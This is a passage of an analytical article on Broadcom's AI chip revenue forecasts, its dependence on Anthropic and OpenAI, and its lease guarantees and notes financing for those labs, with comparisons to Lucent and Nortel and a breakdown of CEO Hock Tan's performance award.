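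Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, added up the customers' plans and got about 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Dividing the revenue forecasts by those figures gave him $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. Tan accepted the total of 30 gigawatts and did not dispute the revenue per gigawatt, which he said proved his point that a custom chip costs less than half as much as a GPU. Later on the call, he told another analyst that Broadcom's revenue was $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt and that he expected it to stay there.

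At the higher rate, 30 gigawatts would bring in between $600 billion and $900 billion. Anthropic's planned 5 gigawatts in 2027 would be worth $100 billion to $150 billion, about as much as Tan expects from all customers in that fiscal year. At the same rate, $345 billion would pay for only 12 to 17 gigawatts, or about half of the 30. Tan did say that he expects "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts to go into production by the end of fiscal 2028, but this shortfall is much larger than that phrase suggests.

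Broadcom sells some customers whole racks, which bring in more per gigawatt than chips alone, so the two figures may describe different products. It also sells networking chips to companies that don't buy its custom chips, which further complicates the sum. The first round of financing under the XPV programme favours the higher range. It was $35 billion for a single gigawatt for Anthropic, which would be a strange amount to raise if Broadcom's share of the bill were only $11 billion or $12 billion. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the money may also pay for other equipment.

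At $20 billion per gigawatt, Broadcom could still reach $345 billion if customers abandoned more than 40 percent of their plans. At $11.5 billion, customers would have to carry out all of their plans. Tan calls his outlook conservative, and the higher rate would make it very conservative. The lower rate would mean he was relying on every customer to finish its data centres on schedule, which he says he does not do. The higher rate fits his account better, but he has not explained why he let Rasgon's estimate stand.

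The claim that shares can be overpriced while demand is strong is easier to accept. An investor has to judge how much profit a company will make, for how long, and what that profit is worth today. A full order book gives only partial information about how much profit the company will make. Even if every gigawatt goes into service, competition between AI labs could push down the price of using their models, and most of the benefit would then go to the labs' customers instead of their shareholders.

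Broadcom's own share price does not seem to reflect wild optimism, though. CRN reported that the shares traded at about $360 after the September results. Tan expects earnings of more than $30 a share in fiscal 2028, presumably on the adjusted basis that Broadcom uses on its calls. Investors were paying about 12 times that profit, or 27 times the latest quarter's annualized adjusted earnings. If they fully trusted the forecast and expected the profits to last, they would probably have paid more. Tan's remark about people with extreme expectations may describe buyers of other AI shares, but by September Broadcom's shareholders seemed to expect less than he did.

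### What Tan assumes about his customers' money

OpenAI could lose money throughout the period Tan's forecast covers and still buy all the chips he expects. Fiscal 2028 ends on 29 October 2028, less than two years away, and young companies often spend more than they earn for longer than that. But the forecast depends on someone funding those losses.

When Tan explained how Broadcom arrived at its figures, he described limits on sites, wafers, substrates and memory, but did not mention money. Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, then asked how customers would finance the 15 gigawatts planned for Anthropic and OpenAI in 2028, and whether most of the money would come through the XPV programme. Tan answered that Anthropic was on its way to selling shares to the public, which would change its credit standing, and that there was less clarity about OpenAI. Thuener said that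 the labs would look for money from many sources and that Broadcom might help in some cases. Neither gave a timetable or an amount. The only financing they had announced under the programme was the $35 billion for Anthropic's first gigawatt.

Tan has a reason to expect that the money will come. He told analysts that each gigawatt could bring a lab $30 billion a year in recurring revenue, which he called "a hell of a business model". He compared Anthropic and OpenAI to two geniuses in a remote place who need help to go to college. If he is right about the revenue, lenders should be willing to finance a gigawatt, since it costs about one year's revenue. But revenue is not profit, as Tan said in Singapore when asked about OpenAI's sales. In September he cited expected revenue as a good reason for Broadcom to help the labs, but in October he told investors not to read too much into the revenue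 OpenAI already had.

These statements do not strictly contradict each other. Tan could think that a lab will probably earn enough to pay for its chips, but that nobody can prove it yet. A supplier might reasonably accept that risk in return for large sales, especially if others share the risk. But he can't keep the doubt about long-run profit entirely separate from a forecast that ends in 2028. Someone who lends money for chips in 2027 expects repayment over the following years, so they have to judge now whether OpenAI will be profitable later. If enough lenders decide that it won't be, orders for 2028 will shrink before anyone knows whether they were right.

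By October, Tan was describing capital as possibly the industry's biggest constraint, yet Broadcom has not changed its outlook since. He may have thought capital limited only how far sales could rise above his forecast, in which case the outlook did not need to change. But if capital limits what customers can buy in the first place, Broadcom reviewed buildings and parts but left out the constraint that Tan now thinks may be the biggest.

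## The case that Broadcom is making the same bet

On the September earnings call, Tan called Broadcom's help for Anthropic and OpenAI "a great investment for us", according to StatementDog. Broadcom's critics would agree that it is an investment. If it is, Broadcom can lose money for the same reasons as the people Tan warned in Singapore, and being a supplier protects it less than his defenders assume.

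Critics point out that the forecasts depend on a few customers and that Broadcom helps finance its own sales, as telecom equipment makers did when they lent to their customers around 2000. Separately, Tan's pay gives him a personal reason to want more AI revenue, whoever finances it.

### Two labs and 30 gigawatts

In September, Bernstein analyst Rasgon added up the customers' delivery plans and pointed out how much of the total came from two companies.

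| Planned capacity in gigawatts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| OpenAI | first shipments | 1.3 | more than 5 | more than 6.3 |
| All customers, by Rasgon's sum | not given | about 10 | about 20 | about 30 |
| The two labs' share | not given | 63% | 75% | 71% |

Anthropic alone accounts for half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028. The total grows by about 10 gigawatts between the two years, and almost 9 of those are for the labs. The second doubling of AI revenue that Tan forecasts therefore depends on the labs even more than the first does.

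The total of 30 gigawatts is less certain than the labs' own figures. Tan gave no gigawatt figure for Google, only a plan to deliver TPUs worth tens of billions of dollars a year, so Rasgon must have estimated Google's part. Subtracting the labs' share and Meta's 3 gigawatts leaves less than 6 gigawatts over two years for Google and two unnamed customers. That seems low for the company that commissioned the TPU. If Google took 5 gigawatts more, the labs' share would fall to about 61 percent.

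Tan expects some of the 30 gigawatts to arrive late, but he did not say whose projects might be delayed. If the labs installed only half of what they plan while everyone else kept to schedule, the labs' share would drop to 55 percent. Broadcom would then depend on them less, but only because it had delivered about 19 gigawatts instead of 30.

Much of the labs' share is still only planned. VectorShift (2026) reports that Tan told analysts in June about a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2027. He also described an agreement to give Anthropic access to 5 gigawatts "beginning in 2027", so some of it may come later. He claimed only a clear line of sight to the 10 gigawatts Anthropic is supposed to add in 2028.

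These plans can change quickly. In March, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Tan expected Anthropic to buy more than 3 gigawatts in 2027, and six months later he expected 5. So far the changes have been in Broadcom's favour, but a customer could presumably cut its plans just as quickly.

Gigawatts do not translate directly into revenue either. Tan expects networking revenue to grow as fast as custom-chip revenue, which would keep custom chips at about 73 percent of the AI total. If the labs buy 71 percent of the custom chips by value and no networking equipment, they will provide about 52 percent of AI revenue in fiscal 2027 and 2028. If they buy the same share of both, they will provide 71 percent of it.

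Broadcom's other chips and its software reduce this dependence somewhat. If their sales hold at the level Broadcom expects for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026, they would bring in about $104 billion over the next two years, on top of the $345 billion forecast for AI. The two labs would then account for roughly 40 to 55 percent of Broadcom's total revenue.

For comparison, Broadcom (2026) estimated that its five largest end customers accounted for about 45 percent of revenue in the quarter to 3 May, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Two companies could soon account for about as large a share as those five did. Broadcom did not name the five, but it warned that losing any one of them could seriously damage its business.

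In the same filing, Broadcom disclosed that one distributor accounted for 42 percent of revenue, up from 29 percent. This is less alarming than it looks because a distributor resells products to other companies. The 42 percent may include sales to several of the large end customers, so adding it to the 45 percent could count some sales twice.

Tan sees an advantage in having few customers. He said deploying chips requires so much joint work on sites, memory and packaging that he is "so glad we have only six customers to deal with". That makes sense for planning production, but it doesn't protect Broadcom if one of the six runs out of money.

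Broadcom could still survive without the labs. If they bought nothing in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and the other customers' share of AI revenue matched their share of the gigawatts, Broadcom would sell about $50 billion of AI chips and $52 billion of everything else each year. That total is close to the roughly $106 billion it expects for fiscal 2026. On these figures, Broadcom is betting its growth on the labs, but its existing business would remain profitable if they failed.

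This calculation leaves out whatever Broadcom had already promised on the labs' behalf, including its orders for parts. Broadcom might find another use for some of those parts, because Anthropic runs the same chips as Google. Arya, the Bank of America analyst, noted on the September call that Google continues to say it cannot get enough computing capacity, so it might take chips that Anthropic no longer wanted. OpenAI's chip has no second large buyer. And if Anthropic failed because demand for AI had fallen, Google would probably need fewer chips too.

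### How a seller's support becomes its revenue

In circular spending, a supplier provides money to a customer, which spends it on the supplier's products. Suppose a lab wants $30 billion of chips and has $20 billion. The supplier lends it $10 billion, delivers the chips and records $30 billion of revenue, although a third of the money was its own. The supplier has exchanged $10 billion of cash for the lab's promise to repay. If the lab never repays the loan, the supplier records the loss years later, long after investors have rewarded it for the sale.

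Fast-growing chip sales can also encourage investors to lend to the labs, because the sales look like evidence of demand for AI. The labs then order more chips. Each party can point to another's spending as proof that its own is sensible. If one lab had to cut back, chip sales would look weaker, investors would be less willing to lend, and other labs would order fewer chips.

A guarantee has a similar effect, but the supplier pays no cash at the start. Without the guarantee, the outside investors who pay for the chips might have refused to fund them or charged much more.

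Besides its guarantees, Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. The loan could pay for about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion commitment to lease TPU capacity for five years, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* (2026), a Reuters report on the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. The debt could be converted into Anthropic shares, which would make Broadcom a part-owner of an AI lab. That would weaken the distinction between supplier and investor on which the defence of Tan's forecasts depends.

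Robert Leitao, managing partner of the investment bank Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies", meaning a bet that they would generate enough revenue to support all the financing they have received. His remark applies to all the lenders and investors behind the labs. Broadcom is among the most exposed of them because it needs the same two companies to keep ordering and to keep paying for what they already have.

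Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, said Nvidia is using a huge part of its financial strength to support sales, and "Broadcom is having to follow suit". On this view, Broadcom has to help with financing to compete. A lab that can get Nvidia's chips on easier terms may not wait for a supplier that wants cash, even if that supplier's chips are cheaper to run.

If Goldberg is right, the support works like a hidden discount. A price cut lowers a company's reported revenue and margin immediately, but a company that guarantees its customer's debt still reports the full price and bears a cost only if the customer defaults. Broadcom's very high margins may therefore overstate what it earns from the labs, because they don't fully reflect the cost of that risk.

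Anthropic sees a problem with depending on one company for both chips and credit. Its prospectus, quoted by KSL, acknowledges "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect its access to computing power. Anthropic also warned that Broadcom's decisions on prices and hardware could limit how much capacity the lab can obtain. A lab that owes its supplier money may find it harder to bargain or switch chips, which benefits Broadcom while the lab is financially healthy.

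Several facts weaken the charge of circularity. Anthropic does not expect to sell any of the notes before it lists its shares, and Broadcom can name another financing partner, so it might never lend most of the $42 billion. Even if Broadcom lent the full amount and every dollar came back as chip sales within two years, the loan would account for about 12 percent of the $345 billion in revenue Tan forecasts.

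The guaranteed deals are a larger part of the forecast. Broadcom and its partners raised $35 billion for Anthropic in June, and AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026) reports a second transaction in October. Together the two deals equal about 28 percent of the $345 billion, though some of the June money paid for chips delivered in fiscal 2026. The money came from outside investors, including large firms that could study Anthropic's accounts before investing.

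Lending to buyers is also common in other industries. Car makers finance their customers' cars, and those sales are considered real because most drivers can repay the loans from their wages. Broadcom's sales similarly depend on whether the labs take in enough money from people and businesses that use AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have large and growing sales, so the spending is at most partly circular. But Tan himself said that most companies get no return on their AI spending, which is a reason to doubt how much of that income will last.

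### Nvidia has more money to lose

Nvidia supported its customers before Broadcom did. The Information's *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, an article on the June deal, says that Broadcom is adopting Nvidia's methods without Nvidia's "deep pockets", and that this makes the strategy "a bigger gamble".

Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, $115.8 billion, was nearly four times Broadcom's. Broadcom also has more debt than cash, partly because it borrowed heavily to buy other companies. If a customer fails, a lender can resell Nvidia's GPUs more easily than Broadcom's custom chips, so Broadcom is more likely than Nvidia to have to pay on a guarantee.

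Broadcom generates a lot of cash, though. It had $13.7 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter, from which it paid $3.1 billion in dividends and repaid $5.6 billion of long-term debt. It could stop making early debt repayments or buying back shares if it had to cover a customer's lease. The maximum liabilities under its June and October guarantees total about $72 billion, or a little more than five quarters of free cash flow at the third-quarter rate.

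Comparing the guarantees with current cash flow may understate Broadcom's risk. Broadcom would have to pay on the guarantees if a lab stopped paying for its chips, and that lab would also have stopped ordering new ones. Broadcom would then have less cash coming in just when lenders were asking for it, as happened to telecom equipment makers after 2000.

### Lucent and Nortel

Lucent, AT&T's former equipment division, and its Canadian rival Nortel sold network equipment to dozens of new telephone and internet companies in the late 1990s. Many of these customers had little revenue and could not borrow enough from banks, so the equipment makers lent them money. By the end of fiscal 2000, Lucent had committed about $8 billion to customer loans and guarantees, equal to roughly a quarter of its annual sales. Nortel had committed less, but still billions of dollars.

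Winstar, a Lucent customer, offered businesses wireless internet connections. In 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's network. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more. A US bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it, which let Lucent record the sales sooner. The court ordered Lucent to return $188 million that Winstar had repaid a few months before it failed, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2009.

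Lucent lost about $16 billion in fiscal 2001, and its revenue fell by more than half between fiscal 2000 and 2002. Nortel lost about $27 billion in 2001. Unpaid customer loans caused only a small part of these losses. Much more came from the collapse in orders, the cost of shrinking the companies and write-downs of businesses bought during the boom. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Nortel filed for bankruptcy in 2009, but it had also had an accounting scandal, so vendor financing alone does not explain its failure.

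Like these companies, Broadcom is supporting young customers that spend more than they earn, while its own growth depends on their orders. Lucent's loans went bad as its sales fell, because both relied on the same customers, and the lost sales did more damage than the bad loans. Broadcom's critics can therefore accept that its guarantees are safer than Lucent's loans and still expect its revenue to fall severely if the labs fail.

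Relative to its size, Broadcom has also promised more than Lucent did. Its revenue over the latest four quarters was $89.1 billion, according to the financial data site Equibles (2026), so guarantees of up to $72 billion equal about 80 percent of a year's sales, compared with around a quarter for Lucent's commitments. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger, because Broadcom's exposure grows as the equipment is installed and falls as the labs pay, and the two guarantees may never reach their maximums at the same time. If the forecast for fiscal 2027 is right and Broadcom adds no further guarantees, the $72 billion maximum will equal only about 43 percent of that year's revenue.

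Broadcom also differs greatly from Lucent. Its operating margin of 54 percent is several times what Lucent earned in its best years. Lucent's operations produced very little cash at the height of the boom, while almost half of Broadcom's revenue becomes free cash flow. Broadcom could absorb a loss of several billion dollars that would have been a crisis for Lucent.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also much stronger customers than Winstar, whose annual revenue never reached $1 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $30 billion in April. Telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable that nobody used for years, whereas AI labs say they are short of computing capacity now. But computing capacity could go unused too if all the planned data centres open at once, since the telecom companies had also expected demand to keep up with construction.

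Lucent lent much of the money itself and had to collect it from its customers, whereas Broadcom shares the risk with outside investors. Broadcom's part is still substantial. Thuener told analysts in September that Broadcom might provide "modest" guarantees where necessary, but the October guarantee covers 72.5 percent of the outstanding lease amounts, according to Equibles' summary.

The history of Lucent and Nortel is therefore a fair warning about lost orders, but it is a poor guide to whether Broadcom would survive them, because Broadcom's profits and cash make it better able to withstand them than either company was. Its shareholders would still suffer a large loss if revenue fell as far as Lucent's did.

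### What Tan earns if the sales arrive

In September 2025 the independent members of Broadcom's board granted Tan a share award that depends on AI revenue over the best four consecutive quarters between the start of fiscal 2028 and the end of fiscal 2030. Tan also has to stay with the company until then.

| AI revenue in the best four quarters | Share of target award | Number of shares |
|---|---|---|
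| $60 billion or less | 0% | 0 |
| $90 billion | 100% | 610,521 |
| $105 billion | 200% | 1,221,042 |
| $120 billion or more | 300% | 1,831,563 |

Results between these levels earn a proportionate number of shares. DIGITIMES (2025), citing Bloomberg, valued the award at about $205 million at the target level and more than $616 million at the maximum. Broadcom's shares reached about $360 after the September results, and at that price the maximum award would be worth about $660 million.

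GuruFocus' *Broadcom CEO Pay Jumps to $205.3 Million on AI Push* reports that Tan's latest annual pay included $202.4 million in shares and $1.2 million in salary. The share figure is presumably the accounting value of the same award, so adding the two sums would count it twice. He will receive none of these shares before the end of fiscal 2030.

Tan would easily earn the maximum award if Broadcom met its forecasts. He expects $230 billion in fiscal 2028 and needs $120 billion, so Broadcom could miss that forecast by almost half and he would still receive every share. The $115 billion forecast for fiscal 2027 does not count, because the measurement period starts a year later. Even if AI revenue stayed at the $21.7 billion a quarter expected by the end of fiscal 2026, Tan would earn about 89 percent of the target award.

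The targets were much more demanding when the board set them, since the maximum award required six times Broadcom's fiscal 2025 AI revenue. Tan now has little reason to exaggerate the 2028 forecast, because sales above $120 billion earn him no more shares under this award. But the targets do give him a reason to make sure that at least one of the two large labs can keep buying.

Without Anthropic and OpenAI, Tan could lose a large part of his award, though the delivery plans allow only a rough estimate. Other customers account for about 25 percent of the gigawatts planned for 2028, and the same share of $230 billion is roughly $58 billion, slightly too little for Tan to receive any of the award. If those customers buy most of the networking chips, however, their total could exceed $100 billion and earn him almost twice the target. Their orders could also grow in 2029 or 2030.

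The award is also based on revenue alone. A sale that depends on a Broadcom guarantee counts as much as a sale to Google, and the published terms do not mention deducting what Broadcom later has to pay lenders. The June guarantee covers five-year leases, so racks installed in 2027 would still be under lease in 2032, two years after Tan receives his shares. A critic could reasonably say that the award encourages him to close financed sales now and leaves some of the possible losses for his successor.

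But Tan has reasons to care about those losses. Broadcom told its shareholders that an earlier award, from fiscal 2023, depends on the share price reaching set levels. As a condition of the newer award, Tan agreed to keep the shares left after tax from the earlier one until November 2030. If he resigns before then without good reason, he generally has to keep them until October 2032. Serious trouble at Anthropic or OpenAI would probably hurt the share price long before a guarantee came due, and Tan would be holding a great many shares.

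The way Tan is paid is only weak evidence that his warning was sincere, because the casino remark cost him little. People generally have less reason to invent a statement that costs them money, so it deserves somewhat more trust than one that earns them money. But Tan criticised people who buy AI shares in general, and he did not lower his forecast or question Broadcom's own share price. The number of shares he receives under the 2025 award does not depend on what investors think of AI in October 2026.

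Parts of the warning may have served Broadcom, since lower expectations are easier to beat. Tan also told an audience of bankers and wealthy investors that capital was the industry's main constraint, which implied that AI companies needed their money. Two weeks later, Broadcom took on its second large guarantee. There is no evidence that Tan planned the remark for either purpose, but it was not clearly against his interests.

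His comments about OpenAI are different. OpenAI will need lenders who believe it can repay them, and Tan said publicly that its sales figure was not evidence of future profit. A chief executive who wanted only to sell more chips would have had good reason to be more encouraging. This part of the Singapore warning gains the most credibility from coming from him, and OpenAI is one of the two companies his own forecast relies on.

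## How much of its customers' risk Broadcom has taken on

If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose its largest customer and could also have to repay lenders. In two deals, it has guaranteed up to about $72.5 billion of the debt that pays for Anthropic's chips. It has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent, which would make it a direct lender to the lab. Broadcom had only begun to discuss financing for OpenAI when Tan spoke in Singapore.

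### The June deal, step by step

The first guarantee, dated 8 June 2026, was part of the first deal on the AI XPV platform, which Broadcom set up with Apollo and Blackstone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, describes how money flows through the deal in its case study *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

Anthropic commits to lease racks of Google's TPUs for five years. A special-purpose vehicle borrows from investors against the promised rent and uses the money to buy the racks. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and gradually repays the debt. Anthropic gets more than a gigawatt of computing capacity without having to raise $35 billion first.

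If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The money from a sale goes to the lenders. If it doesn't fully repay the senior lenders, who have the first claim, Broadcom pays them the rest, up to a fixed maximum.

The vehicle's debt has three layers:

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Place in the queue | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | First | Yes |
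| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | First | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

TNW's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* explains that the debt sits on the vehicle's books, not on those of the company that set it up. Broadcom's reported debt of $59.4 billion therefore does not show how much it has promised here. According to Bloomberg reporting relayed by TNW, the guarantee also earned the senior layers an investment-grade rating. The rating made the borrowing cheaper and opened it to cautious lenders such as insurers.

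Broadcom said in its quarterly report that an unnamed investor partner took over agreements to buy the racks, along with the related leases, and that Broadcom guaranteed the customer's lease payments. Strictly speaking, Broadcom backs Anthropic's lease payments, not the vehicle's debt. The difference is small in practice because the lease payments repay the debt, but it helps explain why published figures for the guarantee disagree.

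Press figures for Broadcom's guarantee range from $25 billion to $31 billion. The best source is Broadcom's filing, which gives a maximum of $29 billion, because the company is legally answerable for what it tells shareholders. Other figures in circulation measure the vehicle's debt. The total is $34.5 billion, usually rounded to $35 billion, and the two senior layers that benefit from the guarantee add up to $30 billion.

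The most Broadcom will back is $1 billion less than the senior debt, probably because the borrowing builds up in stages. Epoch AI expects investors to release the money in about 16 instalments over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. Anthropic will be paying rent on the first racks before the last ones are installed, so the amount Broadcom backs should never reach the full $30 billion.

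The interest rates give a rough idea of what the guarantee is worth. Investors in layer B charge 2.75 percentage points more than those in layer A2. Part of that difference compensates them for being repaid after the senior lenders, so Epoch AI treats it as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support. If Anthropic repays a fifth of the $30 billion each year, the 2.75-point difference comes to about $0.8 billion of interest in the first year and $2.5 billion over five years.

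Broadcom probably earns much more on the chips than the guarantee is worth, which is at most $2.5 billion. Suppose it receives $30 billion from the vehicle and keeps only 30 percent as operating profit, well below its company-wide margin of 54 percent. The guarantee would then be a good trade, because Broadcom would make $9 billion from a sale that might not have happened without it.

The lenders' price may be too low for Broadcom, though. An insurer that lends to the vehicle also holds thousands of other loans, most of which would be unaffected if Anthropic failed. Broadcom would take the loss just as Anthropic's orders stopped, when it would do more harm than the same loss in a good year.

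### What a default would cost

Suppose, for example, that all the racks arrive on the same day and Anthropic repays $6 billion of the senior debt each year, but runs out of money after two years and stops paying. Suppose also that Broadcom sells the racks instead of taking over the lease, and gets $10 billion for them, or 29 percent of the $34.5 billion that the vehicle borrowed to buy them.

The vehicle still owes its senior lenders $18 billion at that point. They receive all $10 billion from the sale, and Broadcom pays them the other $8 billion. The junior lenders lose whatever the vehicle still owes them. Broadcom could cover its $8 billion with less than eight weeks of free cash flow at the latest quarter's rate.

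The last three columns show what Broadcom would pay, which depends heavily on the date of the default and the price of the racks.

| When Anthropic stops paying | Senior debt left | Racks sell for $20 billion | Racks sell for $10 billion | Racks sell for $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as the racks are installed | $30 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $25 billion |
| After two years | $18 billion | nothing | $8 billion | $13 billion |
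| After four years | $6 billion | nothing | nothing | $1 billion |

The $29 billion cap makes no difference in any of these cases. Broadcom would reach it only if Anthropic defaulted immediately and the racks sold for $1 billion or less. The cap therefore gives Broadcom very little protection, and its loss depends mainly on how much rent Anthropic has already paid and how much the second-hand racks sell for.

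Even the full $29 billion would not threaten Broadcom's survival. Its free cash flow was $10.3 billion in the quarter to 3 May, according to Broadcom (2026), so when it signed the deal, the maximum equalled nearly nine months of free cash flow. At the August quarter's rate, it equals a little over six months, or almost nine if Broadcom kept paying dividends.

The racks' resale price is the hardest part to estimate. The racks probably contain Ironwood chips, the version Tan planned to supply to Anthropic in 2026. Broadcom has already begun shipping the successor. A buyer in 2028 could choose newer chips that do more work for the same electricity, so would pay less for old ones.

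Buyers also need data centres to run the chips in, and Google has helped to finance these in much the same way that Broadcom helped with the chips. Epoch AI counts about $15.2 billion of debt at five data centres under construction for Anthropic. Fluidstack, a data-centre company, rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, and Google has promised to bear part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

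This improves Broadcom's position somewhat. If Anthropic failed, Google could have to pay rent on buildings full of TPUs, which it knows how to use better than anyone. If it still wanted more computing capacity, it would have a good reason to take over the racks or find another tenant for them. But it might offer a low price, because few other companies could bid against it.

Taking over the lease could be better than a forced sale if Anthropic had failed but demand for computing was still strong. In the two-year example, Broadcom would pay the vehicle about $6 billion a year plus interest for the next three years, minus any rent it collected from a new user. If demand had collapsed, Broadcom would be paying for chips nobody wanted, and it might do better to sell them quickly at any price.

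### The $63 billion deal

In August, Bloomberg reported that Broadcom was in talks about a much larger financing, with $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt and roughly $30 billion of junior debt, to pay for chips for Anthropic and "other companies". Deutscher (2026), in *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing*, thought OpenAI might be one of them.

By early October the plan had shrunk to $60 billion for Anthropic alone. According to 龙's *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资，AI算力扩张加速转向杠杆化*, this consisted of $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, and Blackstone funds had committed $9 billion of the junior debt. The same article reports early talks on a separate $30 billion for OpenAI, which would bring the total to $90 billion, about what Broadcom had wanted in August. Broadcom therefore seems more likely to have divided one plan into two than to have met resistance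 from lenders.

On 26 October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced the final version of the deal, $63 billion in financing for Anthropic. A new vehicle will buy Broadcom's custom AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Two people familiar with the deal put the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, according to *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. That leaves about $19.5 billion of junior debt.

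| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
| Senior debt | $30 billion | about $43.5 billion |
| Junior debt | $4.5 billion | about $19.5 billion |
| Broadcom's maximum | $29 billion | about $43.5 billion |
| Broadcom's maximum as a share of all debt | 84% | 69% |
| Deliveries | Under way by August 2026 | From 2027 |

In October, Broadcom promised "residual value support" for an amount equal to the senior debt. Residual value is what equipment is worth after some years of use, so Broadcom is in effect promising that the chips will be worth enough to repay the senior lenders. Reuters described this as "effectively providing a significant guarantee", and the result for those lenders is much the same as in June.

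The guarantee covers 72.5 percent of the outstanding lease amounts, according to Equibles, while the senior debt is 69 percent of the vehicle's total borrowing. These percentages can both be right because they are shares of different amounts. Since $43.5 billion is exactly 72.5 percent of $60 billion, Anthropic's lease obligations probably peak at around $60 billion, a little below the total borrowing. The June guarantee has a similar gap because rent starts to come in before the last racks arrive.

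Per dollar guaranteed, the October deal is safer for Broadcom than the June deal. If Anthropic defaulted just after the racks were installed, their price could fall by 31 percent before a sale failed to repay the senior lenders in full, compared with 13 percent in the June deal. The difference comes from October's larger junior layer, whose investors help pay for the chips but are repaid after the senior lenders when the chips are sold.

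However, Broadcom's maximum is 50% larger than in June, and it depends on the same customer. According to AiSeek, the company reported the October deal to the US securities regulator under a heading for direct financial obligations and obligations from off-balance-sheet arrangements. An ordinary sale does not require that heading.

The banks may have announced the $63 billion before all of it was committed. They called Blackstone the only provider of the "committed portion" of the junior debt, which implies that another portion had no committed lender. If Blackstone's share was still $9 billion, about $10.5 billion more had to be raised. The senior debt was more certain, and the banks planned to sell about half of it to buyers of investment-grade bonds, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *博通与美银黑石等达成630亿美元交易，为Anthropic采购芯片提供融资* (2026). Such a sale spreads the risk among more lenders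 but doesn't change Broadcom's promise.

Tan said in the October announcement that the deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth". Two weeks earlier, in Singapore, he had said that a lack of capital was possibly the industry's biggest constraint. The two remarks are consistent if he meant that capital is available to a lab that Broadcom supports. More than two-thirds of the money came with Broadcom's support, so the deal is good evidence that investors trust Broadcom but weaker evidence that they trust Anthropic. The junior debt, which Broadcom did not support, is a better test of trust in Anthropic, and it was the part that lacked a full set of lenders.

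At the June price of about $35 billion per gigawatt, $63 billion pays for 1.8 of the 5 gigawatts Tan plans to deliver to Anthropic in 2027. The other 3.2 gigawatts would cost about $112 billion. Unless Anthropic can pay for them with its own money or borrow without help, Broadcom will face requests for more guarantees.

### The talks about OpenAI

Bloomberg reported on 8 October that the possible debt for OpenAI's chips was about $30 billion, while *The Wall Street Journal* put it at more than $50 billion. Either figure could change, because the talks were at an early stage and no formal process was under way. Broadcom, OpenAI and Blackstone declined to comment.

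If the racks for OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 cost as much per gigawatt as Anthropic's, they would cost about $45 billion in total. Bloomberg's figure would cover two-thirds of the 2027 plan, and the *Journal*'s would cover all of it and the beginning of 2028. Broadcom could also be planning to raise the money in stages, in which case both reports may be about the same talks.

Neither report says how much Broadcom would guarantee. If it backed the same share as in the Anthropic deals, its maximum guarantee would be $21 billion to $25 billion on $30 billion of debt, and $35 billion to $42 billion on $50 billion.

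Each dollar of that guarantee would probably be riskier than a dollar of the guarantees for Anthropic, because Jalapeño has no second large buyer. Lenders would have to expect a sale closer to the $5 billion one in the worked example than the $20 billion one. They could ask Broadcom to guarantee a larger share, or OpenAI to pay a higher interest rate.

Tan voiced his doubts about OpenAI's profits in Singapore four days after Bloomberg reported the talks, when Broadcom might soon guarantee the lab's rent. He may have wanted to avoid praising a customer while negotiating with it, but the simpler reading is that he saw the risk clearly and was considering taking it anyway.

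### The $42 billion of notes

Two separate agreements involve $42 billion. In the October deal, that was the planned size of the senior layer, which grew to $43.5 billion. Outside investors lend that money to a vehicle, and Broadcom pays only after a default. In the other agreement, dated 31 March 2026, Broadcom itself gives credit to Anthropic.

Anthropic published the second agreement as Exhibit 4.4 to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the notes can be used only to cover the quarterly fee that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom for leasing its equipment. Anthropic can cover the fee by giving Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later, so Broadcom never hands over any cash.

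This makes the agreement less alarming than an ordinary loan of $42 billion, because Anthropic cannot spend the money on salaries or on another company's chips. But Broadcom still has to pay its suppliers for the equipment. In a quarter when Anthropic pays with a note, Broadcom delivers the computing capacity in exchange for a promise to pay later.

The notes carry interest of 9 percent a year, which Anthropic does not pay in cash either. Each quarter the interest joins the principal, and the next quarter's interest is then due on the larger sum. A note of $1 billion grows by 2.25 percent a quarter:

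$1 billion × 1.0225²⁰ = about $1.56 billion after five years

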